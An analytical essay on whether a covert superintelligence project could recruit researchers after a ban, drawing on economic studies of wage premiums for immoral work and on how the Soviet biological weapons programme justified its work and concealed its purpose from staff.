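# Scientists' willingness to work on prohibited weapons, and what it implies for a secret superintelligence project

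## The claim that a ban would leave a secret project short of researchers

Many leading AI companies say they intend to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A growing number of scientists and politicians want governments to ban it, arguing that nobody knows how to control it. A ban would stop law-abiding companies, but somebody might continue in secret and would need researchers. Governments and at least one religious sect have recruited scientists to work secretly on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, sometimes in breach of a treaty that their own country had joined. This history is probably the closest evidence there is on who would work on superintelligence after a ban.

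The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. It had 71,390 signatures by July 2026. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, Steve Bannon, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories call for a conditional ban, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would instead outlaw superintelligence in the United States permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders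 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition matter for recruitment. In the launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense". On his reading, the objection is to building superintelligence too early. A secret employer could tell recruits that its own people had solved the safety problem and the rest of the world hadn't caught up, and a researcher who wanted the job might find that easy to believe.

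### Why a covert project is the standard worry

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a possible treaty for a conditional ban. The team is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants a halt. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (common AI chips, about $500,000 in total in 2025) outside a monitored site. Chips are suited to this kind of control because they are expensive and specialised, and frontier AI development takes thousands of them.

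Research is much harder to monitor. Models also improve through better algorithms, so the MIRI draft prohibits some research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), by the draft's lead author, considers how to verify compliance. It cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small tests fail at scale, so a covert project would also need bigger experiments, which would be easier to spot. It could still make a fair amount of progress before anyone noticed.

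Fear of a secret project could destroy a ban even if no such project existed. Governments that distrust each other would have to keep judging whether the other side was cheating. The full version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that leaders may weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

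### The prediction that few would sign up

Advocates of a ban expect that hardly anyone able to work on a secret superintelligence project would agree to do so. They therefore think a ban could hinder such a project even if no one found its hidden chips.

Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to roughly 1–10% of its level before the agreement. He reasons that the work would become a crime, plausibly punishable by prison, and that most people and companies obey the law, in part because they fear getting caught. The work would probably also become heavily stigmatized, and investors would pull out of anything that exposed them to prosecution. He doesn't calculate the range from these reasons, and he calls it informal and speculative. He adds that it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

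The range describes the field's total effort, including the effect of lost investment, rather than the share of researchers who would work for a rich and well-hidden employer. Even if it did describe that share, a secret project would still have people to hire. Scher puts the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands, so a tenth of it could be hundreds or thousands of people.

A bolder number appears in *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The supplement's guess is that a law against publishing clever new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. This figure also has no data behind it, and it concerns publishing, which a covert project would not do anyway.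 The supplement acknowledges that an underground network for sharing results might form, and that some people in the industry who already say humanity should give way to AI might do their best to continue.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, had gone further in a May 2023 essay, and he put stigma ahead of law. He argued that if AI research became as disreputable as, say, white nationalism, researchers sensitive to social pressure would largely abandon it. He imagined parents disowning their children, spouses filing for divorce, landlords refusing to rent, and investors and suppliers backing away for fear of being stigmatised too. Miller thought AI researchers were unusually vulnerable to such treatment because they are used to prestige, not to being despised, whereas decades of hostility have left fields like behaviour genetics with people stubborn enough to bear it. AI researchers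 could also find other work, since cybersecurity and games companies want the same skills. Stigma would also make laws work better, because people would report friends and colleagues who broke them.

But Miller's essay was a forecast about the open AI industry, not about a hidden laboratory in particular. When readers questioned whether a backlash could slow AI, he said he thought it could but was quite unsure.

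A milder argument for the same conclusion is based on researchers' career preferences. Most like to publish, and most like to feel that their society regards their work as good, or at least harmless. Even a ban that can't be fully enforced takes away both. This argument seems the most plausible because it requires only that researchers prefer a respectable job when one is available, not mass outrage.

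### The prediction that researchers would come anyway

Opponents of a ban usually object that it would move the work rather than stop it. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argues that a blanket prohibition is unenforceable and would drive research underground or into the hands of less trustworthy states. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind those that embrace new tools. Any government that believes this has a reason to sign a ban and then cheat.

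Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, argues instead in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. That is persuasive for governments that accept the danger, but not for a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or believes its own engineers have dealt with it, and one such government would be enough for a covert project.

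Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* notes that more than 30,000 people signed an earlier open letter asking for a pause in AI development, yet xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta went on releasing stronger models. This is weak evidence about staffing, because the letter carried no penalty and working at those companies remained prestigious. It does show that a request from eminent people will not by itself produce the stigma Miller described.

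Miller's readers also objected that the things societies have banned through stigma mostly offered narrow gains to a few people, while AI offers gains across the whole economy, and somebody will always want those. Miller replied that the great benefits are speculative and that a public that had turned against AI would stop believing in them. He may be right about the public, but a secret employer has to persuade only the few people it wants to hire.

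The bluntest version of the objection came from a critic who asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The critic was responding to a member of MIRI's team, who had defended the draft agreement against the charge that countries would cheat. The critic argued that cartels have plenty of money and an interest in unusual weapons, that a ban would leave AI chips available but with no legal use, and that being the only group to continue would be very tempting once everyone else had stopped. The critic also expected a surprisingly high number of AI researchers to be ready to defect.

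The MIRI author replied that the chips would keep their legal market, because the agreement lets people keep running today's models under monitoring. The author also argued that few people know how to build frontier AI. Some of them might join a cartel, the author said, but ideology and peer pressure would deter others, and governments could use the methods they already use against terrorist recruitment. Neither side had evidence of how researchers respond to such offers when they estimated that "surprisingly many" or "some" would accept.

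Even if Scher's range is correct, a ban could make the talent pool (the people who have the needed skills and would accept the offer) more reckless as well as smaller. A ban deters people who care about the law and about what others think of them. If 5% of the effort remains, it will come disproportionately from researchers who care less about these things or who believe in the project, and they may be the people least suited to be in charge of a dangerous system.

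### Disapproval, penalty and secrecy

A ban makes people think worse of the work, makes it punishable by law, and forces those who carry on to work in secret. These effects can work against each other, and their combined effect depends on who is hiring. Much of the disagreement comes from treating them as a single pressure on researchers.

Scher considers three kinds of actor: a state with good security and perhaps secret data centres, an established AI company that mostly obeys the law, and rogue academics with few resources. Criminal penalties can deter the company and the academics because their own government can arrest them. But when a state runs the covert project, the government that promised to punish the work is paying for it. It won't prosecute its researchers for taking part, and is far more likely to prosecute them for revealing the project. State funding also replaces the private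 investment lost to the ban. Without the threat of prosecution or lost investment, Scher's argument depends almost entirely on stigma in the case that worries governments most.

Secrecy weakens the stigma because most of Miller's mechanism depends on other people knowing about the researcher's work. A landlord cannot turn away a tenant for a job he doesn't know about. The researcher's own conscience can still deter him, and stigma can still work more slowly by keeping students out of a disreputable field, so that they never acquire the skills. Secrecy also has drawbacks for the employee, beginning with the loss of publication and public credit. Reasoning alone can't settle whether those drawbacks outweigh the protection from disapproval.

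The historical programmes help here because they combined these pressures differently. The table sorts four of them by their status at the time.

| Case | Status at the time | Disapproval | Legal risk for taking part | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War | Secret but lawful | Little, since the public did not know of it | None | High |
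| Strategic Defense Initiative, American missile-defence research from 1983 | Lawful but disputed | Open and strong among many scientists | None | Low: a public programme with classified parts |
| Soviet biological weapons programme after 1975 | Banned by treaty | Strong internationally, but aimed at the weapons and not at known individuals | Little at home, where the state ran the work | High |
| Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway | Criminal | Near-universal once the public knew | Severe | High, and kept from the sect's own government |

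The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to recruitment for a banned project, although it is the usual comparison and Scher himself describes the state threat as a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Its scientists broke no treaty and defied no taboo, and they were working for a country at war. Their example can show that secrecy alone need not put able people off, but not that they would have joined a forbidden project. The Strategic Defense Initiative shows the effect of disapproval without secrecy. Scientists could join or publicly refuse without legal risk, and colleagues could see who accepted funding, so it offers fairly clean evidence of how disapproval affects recruitment.

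A state's covert superintelligence project would most resemble the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but kept employing scientists to do work the convention banned. The government that should have enforced the ban was the scientists' employer, and outsiders who would have condemned them did not know who they were. A project run by a cartel or a group of zealots would be more like Aum Shinrikyo's, because it would have to recruit without a state's money or protection and under constant threat from the police.

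All four cases differ from a superintelligence project in one respect. Scientists making a bomb or a germ weapon could expect it to hurt other people rather than themselves. Browne argues that a nuclear weapon remains a tool in human hands, whereas a superintelligence would act for itself. A researcher who accepts that reasoning must expect to be among the victims, along with everyone he or she knows. That is a stronger reason to refuse than social disapproval, but it will not deter a researcher who thinks the danger is a myth.

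## How stigma changes who will take a job and at what pay

Neither side of the argument about a ban had evidence of how many researchers would accept a secret job. Economists have studied the related question of whether ordinary firms that people consider immoral have to pay more, and who ends up working for them. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned so much because their work was disreputable, and that their pay would drop if public opinion changed, since more people would then enter those professions. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) test his argument in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, using a simple model, Swiss wage data, two laboratory experiments and a survey.

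### The model

In the model, a person accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the pay, c is the cost of the effort, m is how immoral people in general think the job is, and θ (theta) is how much this person minds doing immoral work. The product of m and θ is the moral cost of the job to that person. The value of the person's best alternative, such as a respectable job elsewhere, is u. The lowest w that satisfies the inequality is the person's reservation wage, the least he or she will work for.

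The net pay advantage, w − c − u, is how much better the job is than the alternative, before counting any moral objection to it. The inequality then means that a person accepts the job if θ is at most the net pay advantage divided by m.

An employer that needs a fixed number of people can first hire those who mind the work least, but it must pay enough to attract the last person it needs. If that person's aversion is θ*, the pay has to be u + c + θ*m. A job that nobody thinks immoral would pay only u + c. The difference, θ*m, is the immorality premium, and it rises with m. Schneider and colleagues prove that pay still rises with m when employers respond to higher wages by hiring fewer people.

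By the same reasoning, everyone with a θ below θ* takes the job and everyone above it refuses, which economists call sorting. Those who mind the work least gain the most, because they are paid a premium they didn't need. Real sorting would be less tidy, since people also differ in ability and in their other options.

Schneider and colleagues add that the premium can be tiny if workers care little about morality. A covert project could also pay a small premium even if most researchers care a great deal. The premium depends on the last person hired, and a project that needs few people can hire only those who object least.

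To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5,000 people have the skills to work on superintelligence, their θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the project offers a net pay advantage of 2. If people think the work is mildly immoral (m = 1), everyone with a θ up to 2 accepts, which is a fifth of the group, or 1,000 people. If a ban makes the work seem four times as immoral (m = 4), only the 250 people with a θ up to 0.5 accept.

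| Perceived immorality (m) | Net pay advantage | Highest θ that accepts | People who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 150 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 |

Stigma makes hiring much harder for a large project than for a small one. Even after stigma has removed three-quarters of the pool, a project that needs 150 people can hire them with an advantage of 1.2, which is less than it was already offering. A project that needs 1,000 would have to offer 8. Since a project must pay everyone the same, the total it pays above what its staff could get elsewhere would be 180 for the small project and 8,000 for the large one, about 44 times as much for fewer than seven times as many people.

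These numbers depend on the assumption that θ is spread evenly. The pool would be bigger than 250 if many researchers barely mind the work, and hiring even 150 could be expensive if nearly everyone minds it a lot. The example also treats all 5,000 as equally able, so we can't use it to judge whether the people who remain are any good.

### Adding punishment and secrecy

Schneider and colleagues studied lawful jobs, so their model has no place for prison or for a career spent in hiding. Two extra terms, which are not in their paper, can represent these:

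w − c − θm − pL − s ≥ u

The chance of punishment is p, and its severity is L. The harm that secrecy does to a career is s, which comes from having no publications, no public credit, and a résumé gap that is hard to explain to the next employer.

Unlike stigma, the burdens of punishment and secrecy are roughly the same for everyone, so an employer can offset them by raising pay by the same amount. In the example, suppose that together they make the job worth 1 less to each recruit. At m = 4 and an advantage of 2, only 125 people would now accept, too few for the project. Raising the advantage to 2.2 would bring the number back to 150. In reality some people fear prison more than others, so a heavy penalty would also tend to leave the project with people who are unusually willing to take risks.

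pL could be the largest term for a sect or a cartel, but it is close to zero for a state's own recruits, which leaves s and the stigma.

A ban can also make secret offers more attractive by lowering u, because researchers whose skills are worth most in frontier AI would lose their best lawful jobs. Miller points out that cybersecurity and games companies want similar skills, so the fall might be modest, though probably not for the few people with the most specialised experience. Hardship also lowers u, which is partly why researchers later surveyed Russian weapons scientists about working abroad.

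### Pay in disreputable industries

Employers seem to notice stigma. Schneider and colleagues mention that Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top recruits after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over its users' data, and that tobacco companies warn their shareholders about trouble hiring.

The researchers combined wages from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016 with ratings of how immoral people thought each industry was. They chose the first 20 industries themselves, including tobacco, weapons, gambling and lending, before looking at any wages. To avoid unintentionally favouring industries that suited their theory, they also asked research assistants who didn't know the research question to choose a separate set of 50.

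The table shows how much higher hourly pay was for each additional standard deviation of perceived immorality (a standard deviation measures how widely the industries' ratings varied). The estimates adjust for workers' age, sex, education, experience and region, and for the industry's size and sales.

| Who chose the industries | Who rated them | Wage observations | Higher pay | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
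| The economists | 177 students | 32,638 | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Research assistants | 45 students | 47,935 | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Research assistants | 303 members of the public | 47,935 | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

The two lower estimates deserve more trust because the people who chose the industries for them had no theory to confirm. In a separate comparison, people who made weapons and ammunition earned about 16% more than similar workers in other industries, and people in tobacco wholesaling about 32% more.

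These are correlations, and the industries may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality. The industries are also all legal. A banned superintelligence project could be far more disreputable than a Swiss tobacco wholesaler, and we have no good way to extrapolate these percentages to it. The wage data do show that disreputable but legal employers find staff, at wages most of them can evidently afford.

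### Paying people to do harm in a laboratory

The experiments avoid the problem of correlation by varying only the morality of the job. In the first, held in Zurich in 2017, 240 participants competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a stranger choosing among ten options. Nine earned the stranger a Swiss franc (about a dollar) and added malaria treatment for one child to a donation to UNICEF. The tenth earned the stranger nothing and removed one child's treatment from the donation. In some groups the job was to recommend a good option, and in the others it was to recommend the harmful one while claiming that it would save the most children.

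Pay for the honest job settled near CHF 2.90 a round. The dishonest job paid CHF 2.58 more on average, and the gap grew over time, even though the people who did not take it could see others repeatedly earning good money.

To measure θ, Schneider and colleagues first had everyone play a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, at a possible cost to another player and to UNICEF. Of the 240 participants, 66 lied to their own advantage. In the groups where the job was dishonest, those who had lied asked for work 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the rest, and got it in about 76% of rounds, compared with 50%. Where the job was honest, both kinds of participant behaved almost identically, which is good evidence that the difference came from their attitude to the immoral task.

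Most people who dislike a job of this kind seem willing to take it for enough money. About four-fifths of the more honest participants asked for the dishonest job at least once, even though they had just read about what malaria does to children. The rest never asked for it, although they could have named a price of up to CHF 50 a round.

The malaria experiment warrants some caution because the team didn't enter it in a public registry until three years after the sessions (Brun, Schneider and Weber, 2020, *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*). The entry therefore can't show that they chose their analysis in advance. They did register their second experiment beforehand.

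In the survey, taken a few days before the malaria experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies and charities. Other people rated how immoral these were on a scale from −1 to 1, where Marlboro scored 0.54 and the Red Cross −0.81. Participants who had lied in the dice game still preferred respectable employers, but less strongly than the others did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their willingness was 0.14 lower for each extra point of a firm's perceived immorality, compared with 0.29 lower for the other participants. These were students' answers about hypothetical jobs, but participants who had done more of the dishonest work in the laboratory also said they were more willing to work in disreputable industries.

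### "Someone else will do it"

A participant who refused the malaria job could hope that fewer strangers would receive bad advice as a result, but someone who refuses to join a covert superintelligence project may not expect to prevent any harm. The recruiter can say that the project will go ahead anyway, and that a careful person would do more good by joining. If people refuse immoral work only because of its consequences, this argument should persuade them.

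Schneider and colleagues designed their second experiment, in 2023, to find out. It had 354 participants, again in groups of six, and four jobs in each round. In the immoral version, the job had two parts. The worker chose a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children, and the economists would later show that statement to Americans. The worker also moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. Hardly any participants thought this transfer was ethical. If too few people wanted the work at a reasonable wage, a computer did it instead, so four jobs got done whatever anyone decided. A person who took a job could give up CHF 0.20 to make the transfer smaller, which the computer never did. Everyone knew these rules, so a participant who cared only about consequences had a good reason to take the job.

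The more honest participants still asked for the work less often, 79.4% of the time compared with 96.8% for those who had lied in the dice game, and they wanted more money when they did ask. They held the job in about 44% of rounds, compared with 65% for the liars. One participant gave up the earnings and left the session, knowing that this would not change the donations.

The immoral job also paid CHF 0.55 a round more than a matching job in which people chose a true statement and moved money towards gun safety. Wages fell in the early rounds and then settled. Over the last five rounds, the immoral job paid CHF 0.95, 1.59 times as much as the matching job.

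In the gun experiment, many people did not want to do the work themselves, even though it would happen anyway and a conscientious person could reduce the harm from inside. This is the paper's most useful result for thinking about a ban, because a recruiter could make the same two claims about a banned project. That argument does not remove the effect of stigma, but it may weaken it, since honest participants asked for the job in four-fifths of their decisions. The malaria and gun experiments differ in too many ways to tell from their results how much difference the argument made.

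Other experiments have tested this excuse directly. An early version of one study, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people did not use it where a social norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to use it where there was no norm. The published version, by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm having this kind of effect. Schneider and colleagues also cite experiments in which competition weakened people's moral concerns. If norms do matter here, a ban would deter more researchers when they see the work as wrong than when they see the ban as one more regulation.

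In the gun experiment, people in the immoral job gave up money to reduce its harm in about 34% of cases, while people in the good job gave up money to increase its benefit in only 17%. Schneider and colleagues had expected the opposite, because the immoral job attracted people who cared less. Higher wages in the immoral job may explain part of the gap, since people with more money can better afford a good deed. Once the economists adjusted for pay, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Some workers may also have been easing their consciences.

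The previous section raised the worry that a ban would leave a secret project with the most reckless researchers. This result makes that less certain, because people who accept disreputable work may still take some care over how they do it. The worry remains, though, because across the immoral and good jobs together, the more honest participants paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and the liars 16%, so a project that loses its most scrupulous people would probably become somewhat less cautious. Paying for the better outcome also meant giving up only 20 centimes, which is much easier than delaying a secret project because it might be unsafe.

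### When nobody can see who took the job

In both experiments, group members could see one another's photographs, jobs and wages. A covert project would hide all this. If the participants were reluctant only because they were embarrassed, the results would be weak evidence about secret work.

The embarrassment was probably mild. In another study with people from the same pool of volunteers, participants did not recognise 99% of the others in their session, so most people in the gun and malaria experiments were looking at strangers they would never meet again. Much of their reluctance may have come from their own consciences, but Schneider and colleagues did not test this by running a private version of the experiments.

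Oh (2021), in *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, compared public and private choices in a very different setting. She offered one-day jobs to 630 male labourers in rural Odisha, in eastern India. Every job involved making paper bags, plus an extra task to be done in private. Some extra tasks, such as washing clothes, are traditionally the work of a particular caste. Others, such as washing farm tools, take similar effort but have no link to any caste. Compared with these caste-neutral tasks, acceptance was 23 percentage points lower for tasks linked to a caste ranked above the man's own, and a further 28 points lower for tasks linked to a caste ranked below it.

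Oh told some of the men that she would make their decisions public and kept the decisions of others private, but this made little difference to what they chose. The men were apparently protecting their own idea of who they were, whether or not other people would find out.

In a follow-up with 106 labourers, Oh offered bonuses for switching briefly to another caste's task. Some 43% turned down bonuses of at least ten times their daily wage for as little as ten minutes of the work, 28 percentage points more than for the comparison tasks. Most of those who agreed would do it for a tenth of a day's wage or less. The model's even spread of θ would be wrong for a group like this, because few of the men fell between refusing at almost any price and agreeing for very little.

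If AI researchers were divided in the same way, a ban could make some of them refuse the work at any pay, even in complete secrecy, while leaving the rest cheap to hire. But caste is a poor comparison for a new law. The labourers had grown up with caste rules, whereas today's AI researchers trained when their work was prestigious. A ban might take a generation to produce refusals as firm as the ones Oh found.

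Her results do support dividing stigma into self-reproach, which a person still feels in a secret laboratory, and disapproval from others, which secrecy largely removes. In the 5,000-person example, suppose each accounts for half of m = 4. Secrecy then cuts m to 2, and at a pay advantage of 2 the number of people who accept doubles from 250 to 500. But secrecy is also a burden on the recruit, equivalent to losing s in pay. If s is 1, half of the pay advantage, the number falls back to 250 and the employer has gained nothing. Whether secrecy helps or hurts recruitment depends on whether the relief from disapproval outweighs this burden, and nobody has measured either for AI researchers.

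Self-reproach may also fade with time. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir re-examined a well-known experiment that seemed to show that trading in markets erodes moral values, and found that the erosion came from making the same choice repeatedly. The growing premium in the malaria experiment suggests the opposite, but that experiment lasted 15 rounds in one session, and a covert project might employ people for years.

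A state could easily pay a premium of the size found in these studies. An extra $1 million a year for each of 150 researchers would cost $150 million a year, roughly the price of 4,800 H100 chips at the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft. A government prepared to buy and hide thousands of chips could probably afford that too. Some researchers would refuse any offer, as many of Oh's labourers did, but a project that needs 150 people out of 5,000 doesn't have to persuade them.

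## How secret programmes justified the work and hid its purpose

An employer has to pay an immorality premium only to people who think the job is immoral. It can avoid the premium and choose from more candidates by changing what recruits think. It can give them a reason to believe the work is right, such as that an enemy is doing the same, or it can hide the work's purpose so that they see nothing to object to.

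In the example of the 5,000 researchers, an excuse that made the job seem half as immoral would double the number who accept, from 250 to 500. If the recruits believed they were joining an ordinary lawful laboratory, all 5,000 would accept. Concealment is much more effective, but it only works for jobs that people can do without learning their purpose.

The Soviet biological weapons programme justified its work and hid its purpose for most of two decades, while a treaty its government had signed banned the work.

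### A weapons programme under civilian cover

The Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A few months later the government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, promising to give the programme up. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft, so nobody had the right to inspect.

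Some of the pressure for expansion came from biologists. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had nearly destroyed Soviet genetics, and by 1970 the country was far behind in molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, argued that genetic engineering, then a new technique, could produce new weapons. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, does not confirm the quotation. Several former weapons scientists told Zilinskas and his co-author, Milton Leitenberg, that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ warfare and wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured.

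*Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), a blog post about a talk by Leitenberg, gives a more sympathetic account, in which biologists saw the programme as a way to rebuild their field after a generation of persecution. This gave them an excuse unrelated to the Cold War. A geneticist could tell himself that weapons were what the state would pay for, and that biology would eventually benefit.

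The programme's civilian arm was Biopreparat, which the government founded in 1973 and presented as a pharmaceutical agency. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, or the agriculture and health ministries, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Ministry of Defence had five more facilities. Institutes used post office box numbers in place of addresses. About 15% of Biopreparat's work really was civilian, according to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), so managers had something true to tell local people.

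The cover was easy to keep up because the early stages of the work look innocent. People grow bacteria the same way for a vaccine, an industrial product or a weapon, as *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) points out. The book is the memoir of Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's second-in-command before he left for the United States in 1992. His first posting was to a plant in Omutninsk, a town in western Russia, that officially made pesticides. The guards at its gate wore no uniforms, and Alibek's new commander told him off for arriving in uniform.

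### What each employee heard

Managers used a graded set of cover stories, which they called legends. The "open legend" was that an institute did ordinary civilian research. Employees who could see that this was untrue were told the "closed legend", that the institute was secretly doing research the treaty allowed, on defence against germ weapons. Only employees with a third level of clearance were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff (about 0.7%) had this clearance, according to the University of Maryland slides.

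In a 2000 interview, Serguei Popov, who ran a department at Vector, recalled at least four levels of secrecy. Lieberman (2004) submitted the interview to the United States Senate in *Testimony of The Honorable Joseph Lieberman*. People at the third level learned the true purpose of some projects, and people at the fourth learned how the projects fitted together. Popov was at level three and saw level-four documents only once. He believed there was a further level for the government alone.

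The closed legend was convincing because a real defensive programme existed. The Soviet Union's anti-plague institutes worked to control dangerous diseases, and from the 1960s they also led the country's research on defence against germ weapons. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) explains that if a local official grew curious about a Biopreparat institute, managers could say that its work was defensive and therefore secret. This story also accounted for the fences and the presence of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

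Most anti-plague scientists contributed to the offensive programme without knowing about it, so they never had to decide whether to help make weapons. They had orders to report especially virulent strains they found in the field to Biopreparat and the military. Analysts at the Ministry of Defence also followed their research and requested whatever looked useful.

Zilinskas concludes that even within the offensive programme, most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. But Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand (quoted in the University of Maryland slides).

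A list of clearances shows what managers told people, but not what people worked out for themselves. About half of the 50 to 60 people in Popov's department were researchers. If the department and clearance figures come from about the same period, his department had nearly as many researchers as Vector had people cleared to know about the weapons. Many researchers must have done weapons work without an official explanation, and some of them surely guessed its purpose. Former employees also have a reason to say they didn't know. A large group probably suspected the truth and avoided asking.

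### How three scientists came to the work

In April 1975 a man in civilian clothes visited a military medical faculty in Tomsk, in Siberia, to interview students who had specialised in infectious diseases, including Alibek, then 25. The visitor said he worked for an organisation attached to the Council of Ministers, the country's highest government body, and that the job had "something to do with biological defense". He told Alibek not to tell even his parents about the conversation. The interview lasted less than ten minutes. Alibek assumed the man was hiding something, but he was too flattered to care, and he thought the job would be in Moscow. Some of his classmates guessed that he was going into secret biological work.

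At Omutninsk, Alibek signed a pledge of secrecy and received forms that described the research as defensive. A KGB officer then told him in private that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty prohibiting biological weapons. The officer said the Americans had signed it too, but were lying. Alibek replied that he believed this as well. The conversation took five minutes, and Alibek and Handelman write that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

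The KGB officer offered the excuse only after Alibek had taken the job, moved across the country and signed the pledge. By then, refusing would have meant giving up the career he had started, and might have had much worse consequences.

Popov joined through his wife, a student of Lev Sandakhchiev, who was keen to hire him in 1975 and later became head of Vector. The work of making artificial genes was new and exciting, and Popov remembered freedom and a sense of discovery at the institute. He said people got involved step by step, signing papers as they went, until there was no way back.

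Domaradskij had fought plague for much of his life before he helped turn it into a weapon. As head of the research council, he can hardly have been deceived about the work's purpose, so he had to justify it to himself. *Return to Obolensk*, a chapter about him on the website of the bookseller Powell's, reports that he saw his work as making "strains, not weapons". He remarked that the only cannons he had ever seen were in museums. He also denied that any weapon is more humane than another, so in his view he might as well have been researching better guns.

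Domaradskij's first excuse depends on the division of labour, because a person who never sees the finished weapon can say that somebody else made it. His second is more troubling for advocates of a ban, because he didn't share the belief behind the Biological Weapons Convention that germ weapons are especially repugnant. A researcher who saw no special wrong in building superintelligence would be just as hard to shame.

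All three men had reputations to repair when they later chose to talk, and Alibek and Popov did so after emigrating. Zilinskas notes that nobody from the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories has spoken truthfully about the programme. We therefore know least about the people who worked there, and they may have felt less need than anyone to explain themselves.

### How many people, and how far to trust Alibek

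Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 Biopreparat employees and that over 60,000 people worked on biological weapons in all. In his memoir, he puts Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in military and civilian laboratories, plus roughly 10,000 in Ministry of Defence laboratories.

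The same page describes Biopreparat's staff as more or less evenly divided between developing new weapons and working on cures and antidotes. If so, only about 15,000 of its 30,000 employees were developing weapons, and many of those would have been technicians or maintenance workers. If Vector's clearance rate applied everywhere, there would have been about 210 official insiders in Biopreparat, or about 430 in a programme of 60,000. These are rough estimates, because Vector may not have been typical.

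Alibek helped to run Biopreparat, so he should have known how many people worked for it, but he is a less reliable witness on other matters. When asked about him at the talk Wellerstein attended, Leitenberg answered that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Alibek's memoir opens with a meeting about arming SS-18 missiles with disease agents, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found in their book that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

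Alibek also justified his work to himself with a doubtful story. As a student, he studied a 1942 outbreak of tularemia, an infectious disease, near Stalingrad and decided that Soviet troops had deliberately spread it among the Germans. He writes that the moral case for using any weapon against an enemy bent on annihilating his country seemed irrefutable to him at the time. The University of Maryland slides call the Stalingrad allegation spurious. If they are right, Alibek drew an important justification for his career from an attack that never happened. He may have sincerely believed it happened, which is what matters for recruitment.

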